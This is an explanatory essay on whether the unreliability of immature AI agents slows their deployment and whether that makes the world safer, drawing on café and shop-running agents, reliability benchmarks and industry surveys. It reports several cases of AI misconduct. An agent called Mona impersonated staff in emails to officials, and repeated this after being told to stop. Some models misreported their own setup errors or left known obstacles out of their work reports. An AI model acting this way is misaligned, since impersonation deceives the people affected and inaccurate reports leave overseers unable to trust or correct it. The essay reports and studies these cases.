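# Does the unreliability of immature AI slow its deployment, and does that make the world safer?

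## What is immature AI, and why might its flaws affect safety in two opposite ways?

Immature AI is AI that can do a task but can't be relied on to do it. The term fits many of the AI agents now in use. An AI agent uses tools to take a series of actions, such as sending email, browsing the web, or placing orders, while a simple chatbot only answers questions. Unreliability affects safety in two opposite ways. Customers and regulators are slow to trust a system that fails without warning, which may leave time to study it before much depends on it. But if people run the system anyway, its flaws cause harm, and those most willing to run it may be the least careful.

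### Capability without reliability

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini model, had a budget of $21,000 and sent instructions to human baristas over a workplace messaging app. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It bought too much bread on some days and missed the bread order on others, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the first week, when Mona bought 120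 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

The café has still not made a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it logs fewer than ten purchases most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model match or exceed the takings. Plenty of human managers lose money on a new café, so the losses are weak evidence that the AI is unreliable. The trouble with the bread is better evidence, because Mona was plainly able to order bread. A member of Andon's staff blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, because Mona had no record of an old order once it dropped out of the window.

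Capability is what a system can do at its best on a task. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it is meant to do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task four times in five, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once, but only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding every time. The 99.97% is useful for judging whether the agent can do the task at all, but someone who has to open a café five mornings in a row needs it to succeed every time.

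Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure kills people:

- consistency: whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions;
- robustness: whether it copes when conditions change, for instance when a user rephrases a request or a tool breaks;
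- predictability: whether its stated confidence is a guide to when it will fail;
- safety, in a narrow sense: how much harm its failures do.

All four are independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can still be unreliable. Vendo, another Andon agent, showed poor robustness in a trial where about 25 journalists sent it requests at the same time. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. Andon's chief executive conceded that it is "really good" with a single task but overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

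The capability-reliability gap is the distance between what a system can do sometimes and what it does dependably. The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the gap has been a major barrier to useful agents. (*How unreliable are current AI systems?* covers measurements of the gap.) A new or powerful system can still have this gap, so a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can be immature even though a pocket calculator is not. Success at hard tasks also does not guarantee success at easy ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls current capabilities "jagged" because systems that answer expert questions in science still struggle to count the objects in a picture.

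### Two arguments from the same flaw

The argument from delay is the hopeful one. The title after each step names the section that tests it.

1. AI systems fail often, and in ways their users cannot foresee. (*How unreliable are current AI systems?*)
2. Buyers and regulators therefore hold back, and fewer systems go into use. (*Does unreliability hold back rollout?*)
3. Researchers use the delay to find dangerous behaviour and learn how to prevent it. (*Does slower rollout give useful time for study?*)
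4. The systems that eventually take on consequential work are safer for it. (*Does making AI more reliable make it safer?*)

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports a strong version of the second step. It predicts that a system will have to perform reliably in minor jobs long before anyone gives it important ones, and that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth a company's money. Andon's café is a small example of the third step. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the company describes the café as a controlled setting for finding failures before agents operate without oversight. Still, the third step does not follow from the second, because developers can use a delay to make their systems more capable, or for nothing in particular.

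The argument from careless deployment starts from the same first step and goes elsewhere.

1. AI systems fail often, and in ways their users cannot foresee. (*How unreliable are current AI systems?*)
2. Some companies, states or individuals deploy them anyway. (*Why would some actors deploy unpredictable systems anyway?* and, for armed forces, *Does unreliability restrain military use of AI?*)
3. Accidents follow. (*What happened when unpredictable systems were deployed early?*)
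4. Careful competitors lose ground to the careless and lower their own standards to keep up. (*Why would some actors deploy unpredictable systems anyway?*)

This second chain depends on two ideas from economics. An externality is a cost of an actor's decision that falls on others. If a firm's unreliable product mostly hurts people who are not its customers, the firm has less reason to wait. A race is a competition in which going first brings an advantage and taking care slows a competitor down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety are historically common, and list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among their examples, but they attribute them to firms that could push the cost of accidents onto others. They argue that the race ended where regulators made firms bear that cost. They offer self-driving cars as a counterexample to the second chain. Waymo, which they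 describe as the conservative company, came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

Both arguments can be right about different organizations. A hospital may wait to deploy unreliable AI while a startup goes ahead. Total risk depends on how much of the use each group accounts for, and on whether careless organizations take the business that careful ones turn away.

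### A simple accounting of harm

Three factors are enough to put the arguments on the same footing:

**expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × severity of a failure**

Immaturity makes an AI system more likely to fail each time it is used. If it also discourages people from using the system, total harm can rise or fall. When failures are equally severe, a system that fails five times as often per use does less harm overall only if people use it less than a fifth as much, so mild reluctance among buyers is not enough.

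The total also depends on which deployers stop using the system. In a hypothetical example where every failure is equally severe, careful deployers see fewer failures per use than careless ones because they supervise the system. An immature version doubles the failure rate for everybody.

| Situation | Careful deployers | Careless deployers | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature system | 900,000 uses at 1% = 9,000 | 100,000 uses at 5% = 5,000 | 14,000 |
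| Immature system; the careful cut their use by 80% | 180,000 uses at 2% = 3,600 | 100,000 uses at 10% = 10,000 | 13,600 |
| Immature system; the careless also take over half the uses that the careful gave up | 180,000 uses at 2% = 3,600 | 460,000 uses at 10% = 46,000 | 49,600 |

In the middle row, careful deployers cut back drastically, which barely offsets the higher failure rate. In the bottom row, their cutting back makes things much worse because the work moves to people who do it badly. These results depend on the numbers chosen, and the sections on rollout and careless deployers are largely about finding the real ones.

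The lapses also vary in severity. When Mona forgets an earlier order, its owners end up with a shelf of extra napkins. A similar lapse affected someone's job in San Francisco, where an Andon agent called Luna manages a shop. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna, having forgotten the policy it had written itself, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

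The formula leaves out the benefits that people forgo when they hold a system back. It is also an average, which can hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues also score safety by multiplying the chance of a violation by its expected severity, but they keep that score out of their overall reliability figure, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still get a good combined score. Finally, the formula describes a single moment, whereas the argument from delay involves a trade over time, with fewer uses now in exchange for rarer or milder failures later. *Under what conditions is caution favoured?* accounts for time by using the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. It also examines pacing, the policy of holding the growth of capability to the speed at which safety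 measures improve.

### Uses the public does not see

A count of AI uses should include those inside AI companies. Public deployment is the release of a model to customers or the general public. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without release. Unreliability may not slow public and internal deployment equally.

For example, *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop for staff in its San Francisco office lunchroom. The first version lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. A later version, with newer models and better tools, mostly stopped losing money but nearly entered into an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law. Anthropic judged the agent "not quite" ready to run a vending machine in somebody else's workplace, though by then the company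 had already opened branches of the shop in its New York and London offices.

Only snacks were at stake, and the staff enjoyed catching the agent's mistakes. But the same pattern could hold when the stakes are higher. A developer's own engineers know a model's weaknesses, can check its work and may benefit a good deal from it even if it often fails. If so, unreliability would delay only public deployment, while the company kept using the model internally. That would limit the delay the hopeful argument relies on. Outsiders would also have fewer chances to see the model fail, which is a problem for the argument because it depends on people studying those failures.

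### Three reasons to hold a system back

A company may hold a model back because the model performs poorly, because it is misaligned (it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend), or because it is too good at something dangerous. Poor performance is fully a form of immaturity, misalignment is only partly one, and dangerous capability is not one.

Dangerous competence is the easiest to set apart. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The worry was that the models might be good at this, so making them more dependable would add to the worry.

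Misalignment is harder to classify. Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials under the name of an Andon employee because it reasoned that they would answer a human sooner. PYMNTS reported that after being told to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name. The first email was a competent step that nobody had approved, not a blunder like buying too many napkins. The second is ambiguous because Mona, which lost track of its own bread orders, may have lost the reprimand too. That would make the repeat a failure of reliability, but if the reprimand was still in its context window, the repeat suggests misalignment. Unreliability covers erratic departures from instructions but not steady pursuit of the wrong goal. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing aims its user does not share.

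The distinction decides what counts as evidence. When a company withholds a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, caution has slowed a rollout, but unreliability has not. Several of the models that companies withheld in 2026 need sorting in this way, a job for *Does slower rollout give useful time for study?*

### Why reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the engineering discipline that deals with hazards in whole systems, has long held that making a system more reliable does not always make it safer. Dobbe (2025) applied her point to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*. He argues that a single component, such as an AI model, can be reliable, but that safety is a property only of the whole system in which it works, including the operators, their training, the rules they follow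 and the people affected. Improving reliability used to be a fair stand-in for improving safety because most accidents began with a broken part, but in complicated systems accidents also happen when every part works.

So high reliability is not sufficient for safety. Dobbe's example is facial recognition, which malicious people can use to persecute a minority more effectively when it is accurate. The example is sound, but it involves deliberate misuse, and Leveson's claim also covers accidents. It does show that the three-factor formula, which counts failures, leaves out harm that a system does while working perfectly.

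High reliability is not necessary for safety either. Airlines use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong. The errors can be expensive, but they are rarely dangerous, because live measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Similarly, Mona's suggestion to cook eggs in the oven was hazardous, but the café was safe because a barista was there to catch the mistake. But Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist in Stockholm, told reporters in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* that mistakes like the café's can hurt people if the AI has no organisation around it and nobody attends to them.

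The same failure rate can therefore be acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable working on its own. The checking also has to be effective. When Anthropic added a second agent, as chief executive, to supervise the one running its shop, the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring the shopkeeping agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped far more.

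People also check a system less as it improves. If an agent nearly always gets the bread order right, people will stop reading the orders and may then let it handle the payroll. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. As failures become less likely, it can lead people to use the system more often, for tasks where a failure would do more harm, or both.

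## How unreliable are current AI systems?

If one wrong step ruins a task and the steps are independent, an AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Small differences in the error rate therefore have a large effect on the chance of completing a long task.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
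|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The same calculation applies to whole jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. That is fast progress, but a player who wins exactly 90% of runs wins five in a row only 59% of the time.

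Assuming that steps are independent underestimates an agent's chance of success when it can notice and repair its mistakes. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but fixes four out of five of those errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to 82%.

An agent can only fix an error if it recognises it as one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their token budget, the cap on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed the blanks but reported them as a key finding about the models rather than a flaw in its own setup.

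### What the systems can do when something checks their work

Current systems are capable despite their unreliability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* reports that the proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every deduction. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*.

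To write a proof of that length, a model only needs to get each line right sometimes, because Lean rejects a faulty line and the model can try again until the line passes. A wrong attempt only uses computing time. Without this check, by the arithmetic above, a model that makes one error per million lines would write 17 million lines without an error about once in 24 million attempts.

El País also describes an experiment in which an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 proposed small proteins meant to bind to five biological targets linked to cancer and immune disorders. Of the 322 candidates tested in the laboratory, 35 bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five. An 11% success rate would be far too low for a café's bread orders, but it is very good for a laboratory that can test every candidate.

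Agents have also become useful at ordinary office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, so a person has to find the failures in the other 27.4%.

### The Princeton study of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton built 12 metrics for their four dimensions of reliability and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest models dated from early 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, dated from the first half of 2026.

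| Dimension | Metrics | Result in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; steady use of time and money | outcomes still vary from run to run; agents pick similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | coping with broken tools; with changed data formats; with rephrased instructions | most models cope with broken tools and new formats; rephrasing still throws many of them off |
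| Predictability | calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | calibration is better; discrimination is better on one benchmark only |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule; how much harm the breach does | far fewer breaches, mostly of low or moderate severity |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which tasks to check.

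The metric for consistent outcomes has a simple formula:

**outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²**

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes in five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two agents with the same 60% success rate can therefore have different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, while one that succeeds three times in five on every task scores 0.04. An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but would have no safe way to divide the work with the second.

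The Princeton group used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. The group also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

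Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Flawed test questions do not explain the inconsistency, since removing the faulty airline tasks did not reliably improve consistency. Removing them did improve almost all the predictability scores, because agents no longer looked overconfident when they were right and the answer key was wrong.

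The headline finding makes progress look slower than it was. The overall score leaves out safety, where newer models improved markedly. It includes robustness to broken tools and changed formats, where most models already scored near the top of the scale. It also counts whether a model repeats the same actions in the same order, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who wants a refund.

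The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The group tried only one scaffold on each (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), and another might have produced a different profile. An AI model, which can make mistakes, judged the safety violations. Where possible, the group set the models' randomness to zero, so users who run them at other settings may see less consistency than the study found. The study also used only five runs, so an agent that succeeded by coin flip would average 0.2 on outcome consistency, not 0.

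Newer models still vary between attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that requires a model to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, but it is unclear how much of that is inconsistency and how much is questions it can't answer. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails on the remaining questions, to 91%, if it has the same chance of getting each question right.

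### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' reliability varies with the time a task takes people. It estimates how long skilled people need for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has each agent attempt every task six times, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both describe the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

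Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |

If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, as in the compounding example, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). The real shares are smaller, so agents fail on short tasks more often than that model predicts. Some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length. METR found that the older GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results count as inconsistency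 in the Princeton sense. A user can learn to avoid tasks that the agent always fails.

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This is weak evidence that capability is growing faster than reliability. As METR (2026) points out, the fitted curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can lower the estimate of the 80% horizon. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% interval of 27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon.

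METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure depends too heavily on the shape of the curve to be very informative. So for many jobs, nobody has measured the horizon at the reliability an employer would want.

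The newest models can do far longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is still between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon, then for a model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time, the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time would take a person four to eight hours.

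At that doubling time, closing the five- to tenfold gap takes 2.3 to 3.3 doublings, or about 8 to 12 months. Earlier models fit this fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes on an earlier version of the tasks, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. So for well-specified technical work, agents seem to go from a 50% to an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length in under a year. A delay that short gives limited support to the argument that slower deployment makes the world safer, though 80% is also a low standard for an agent that works alone.

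The lag may be longer for messier work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. It argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that METR's doubling time applies to all office work.

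### Tests on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clearer.

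Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

These scores measure the quality of the work, not its consistency. A model that left out the same third of the requirements every time would score 65% while being entirely consistent, and an editor could plan for the omissions. More worrying for reliability, the models tended to rank their own output above better work by people. A model that can't detect its own poor work is unlikely to flag it for help at the right moment, so a person has to review everything. Firms weigh the cost of that review when they decide whether to deploy (*Does unreliability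 hold back rollout?*).

AI agents are quickly getting better at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with what a professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later matched the professional on 15.8%. El País reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.25% (99 of 240 projects) by November 2026. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, where many misunderstandings begin.

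### Does enough capability bring reliability?

A high enough success rate guarantees consistency, which partly supports the idea that reliability needs no separate attention because a capable enough model will have it anyway. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. That minimum falls to 0.64 at a 90% success rate and 0.04 at 60%, so a middling success rate guarantees almost no consistency.

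Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks on which models fall far short of that. This reply is too dismissive when the task is fixed. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. But people don't keep giving AI the same tasks. An employer who always assigns the hardest job an agent can sometimes do will always have an immature agent, however capable it becomes.

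The newest models also show that high capability does not guarantee dependable work. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it on that index but trails it by 17 points on Epoch's measure of real work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought was in the past. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

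In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Someone who relies on an agent's report to decide what to check could therefore miss more failures with the newer, more capable models than with the one they replaced.

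## Does unreliability hold back rollout?

Unreliability mainly limits how much organisations let AI do on its own, and has less effect on whether they use it at all. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems in early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. Businesses have also deployed many unreliable AI agents, but usually with tight restrictions.

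### How unreliable agents get into production

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Their main findings come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about agents already serving real users, some of them in pilots. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

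This raises a puzzle, which the paper calls a paradox. If reliability is the main bottleneck, it is odd that so many agents have got past it. The explanation is that developers restrict an agent until its failures are cheap or somebody catches them. They do this in several ways:

- Read-only access. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system.
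- Sandboxes. An agent works in an isolated copy of a system, and its changes have to pass automatic checks before they reach the real one.
- Short runs. 68% of the agents take at most 10 steps before a person steps in, and 47% take fewer than five.
- Human review. 74% of the developers rely on people to check whether the output is correct.
- Forgiving users. 52% of the agents mainly serve the organisation's own employees, who can spot mistakes before they reach a customer.

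Short runs help because errors have fewer steps in which to compound. If a person corrects an agent's work after every five steps, a mistake wastes at most five steps instead of ruining the whole task.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It handles each stage alone but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran only in a sandbox.

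Unreliability can also delay the adoption of newer models. Developers tune their prompts and tests to how one model behaves, and these may stop working with the next model even if it is more capable. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

These restrictions reduce two of the three factors in the formula for expected harm, the likelihood and severity of harmful failures, but the third, the number of uses, can keep growing. The argument from delay is that unreliability leads people to deploy fewer systems. Pan and colleagues' results support a weaker version, in which people deploy unreliable systems early but give them little freedom.

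Their study can't rule out the stronger version, because it covers only agents that reached a pilot. Firms may have abandoned many others as too unreliable, or never started them. The sample is also small and came largely through the researchers' own professional networks. The 68% figure comes from 60 answers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies with a commercial interest in agents helped fund the work. Still, research prototypes in the wider survey ran for many more steps than deployed agents did, as one would expect if developers reduced an agent's autonomy before deploying it.

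### The cost of catching mistakes

Whether an unreliable agent is worth using depends heavily on how easily people can check its work. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at a task that would take a person an hour. If someone checks the result, they catch every mistake and do the task themselves when the agent has failed. Without a check, mistakes go through and take time to deal with later.

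| Situation | Average time saved per task | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A check takes 10 minutes | 38 minutes | 17% |
| A check takes 50 minutes | −2 minutes | 83% |
| No check; a mistake costs 30 minutes | 42 minutes | 33% |
| No check; a mistake costs 1,000 minutes | −152 minutes | 94% |

The agent is equally unreliable in all four rows, but a sensible firm would use it in only two of them.

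Programming often fits the top row. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case in which compilers and test suites can verify much of the work automatically. Anthropic, which sells coding models, reports that nearly 90% of the organisations it surveyed use AI to help with coding. That figure may be high because of who answered, but few other uses of AI come close to it. The insurance agent has no such check, so its developers find out about an error when a patient's approval comes late or somebody loses money.

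Even in programming, the checks catch only some errors. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* contrasts buggy code, which people can spot and fix, with code that contains a hidden security flaw. A developer who relies on the tests may place a task in the top row of the table when it belongs in the bottom one. So fast adoption is good evidence that adopters think errors do little harm, but weaker evidence that they are right.

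### Surveys of rollbacks and trust

In a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, reported in ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, 74% said they had rolled back or shut down a customer-service agent because of governance failures. Yet 98% were increasing their investment in AI, and 88% expected to have agents in full production within a year.

Sinch, a communications company, commissioned the survey and has an interest in the result, because its product chief argues that communications infrastructure should supply the safety systems that customers' engineers now build themselves. The 74% is also a poor measure of how far deployment shrank, since a company that pauses one of its ten agents counts as much as a company that gives up on agents altogether.

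The most common reason for the rollbacks was exposure of customer data (31%), followed by hallucinations (confident false statements) or risks to the brand (22%) and a lack of auditability (16%). The first two are mostly cases of an agent failing to do what it was meant to do. But a company may also withdraw an agent that works well if it can't prove that to an auditor.

Companies that described their safeguards as fully mature were more likely to have rolled back an agent, and 81% had done so. Sinch attributes this to their noticing failures sooner. If so, some of the companies that never rolled back an agent have agents that are failing unnoticed, and with better monitoring, unreliability would slow deployment more.

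*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys that VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran among its own readers and panel members. In July, 75% of surveyed organisations that deploy autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or were building towards that within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

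It would be natural to conclude that companies had lost trust in their agents over the summer, but there are three reasons for doubt.

1. July may have been unusually high. Machine Learning Times gives the June figure as two-thirds, so the fall over two months was about 11 points, provided the June question covered the same kind of firm. August's figure comes from roughly 118 organisations, which gives it a margin of error of about nine points by itself.
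2. Different people answered each month, and they chose to take part. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools went from 31% to 59% between July and August. Real companies seldom change tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. Plumb notes that the fall also appears among people with the final say on purchases (from 88% to 61%), but they too were different people each month.
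3. Failures do not seem to make companies cautious in any simple way. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July results, reports that full trust in automated tests nearly tripled in a month, although just as many firms as before had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer. Firms that had been through such a failure were the most likely to remove humans from the loop.

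That last result could arise without any company loosening its controls after a failure, because companies that give agents more freedom will suffer more failures. Either way, it counts against the idea that bad experiences reliably lead to restraint. By August, 61% of organisations that test agents before release had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer within the past year, and 32% of those with autonomous agents already allowed some changes without review.

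Two more industry surveys found the same mixture of restriction and spending. Fortune (2025) reports a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services. In that survey, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) is a survey by ChapsVision, a software vendor, of its own market. Reliability and hallucinations were the most commonly named barrier, at 43% of enterprises, while 71% said they were investing "a lot". These companies all gain if customers see trust as a problem that the right product can solve, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The general pattern is more credible, because Pan and colleagues also found it when they asked engineers how they had built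 their systems.

### Why firms say they do not use AI

Taken at face value, official statistics suggest that unreliability does little to slow rollout. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council that advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% worries about data protection. In Britain, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a government survey of 3,500 firms, found that the leading obstacles were no identified use for AI (71%) and limited skills (60%).

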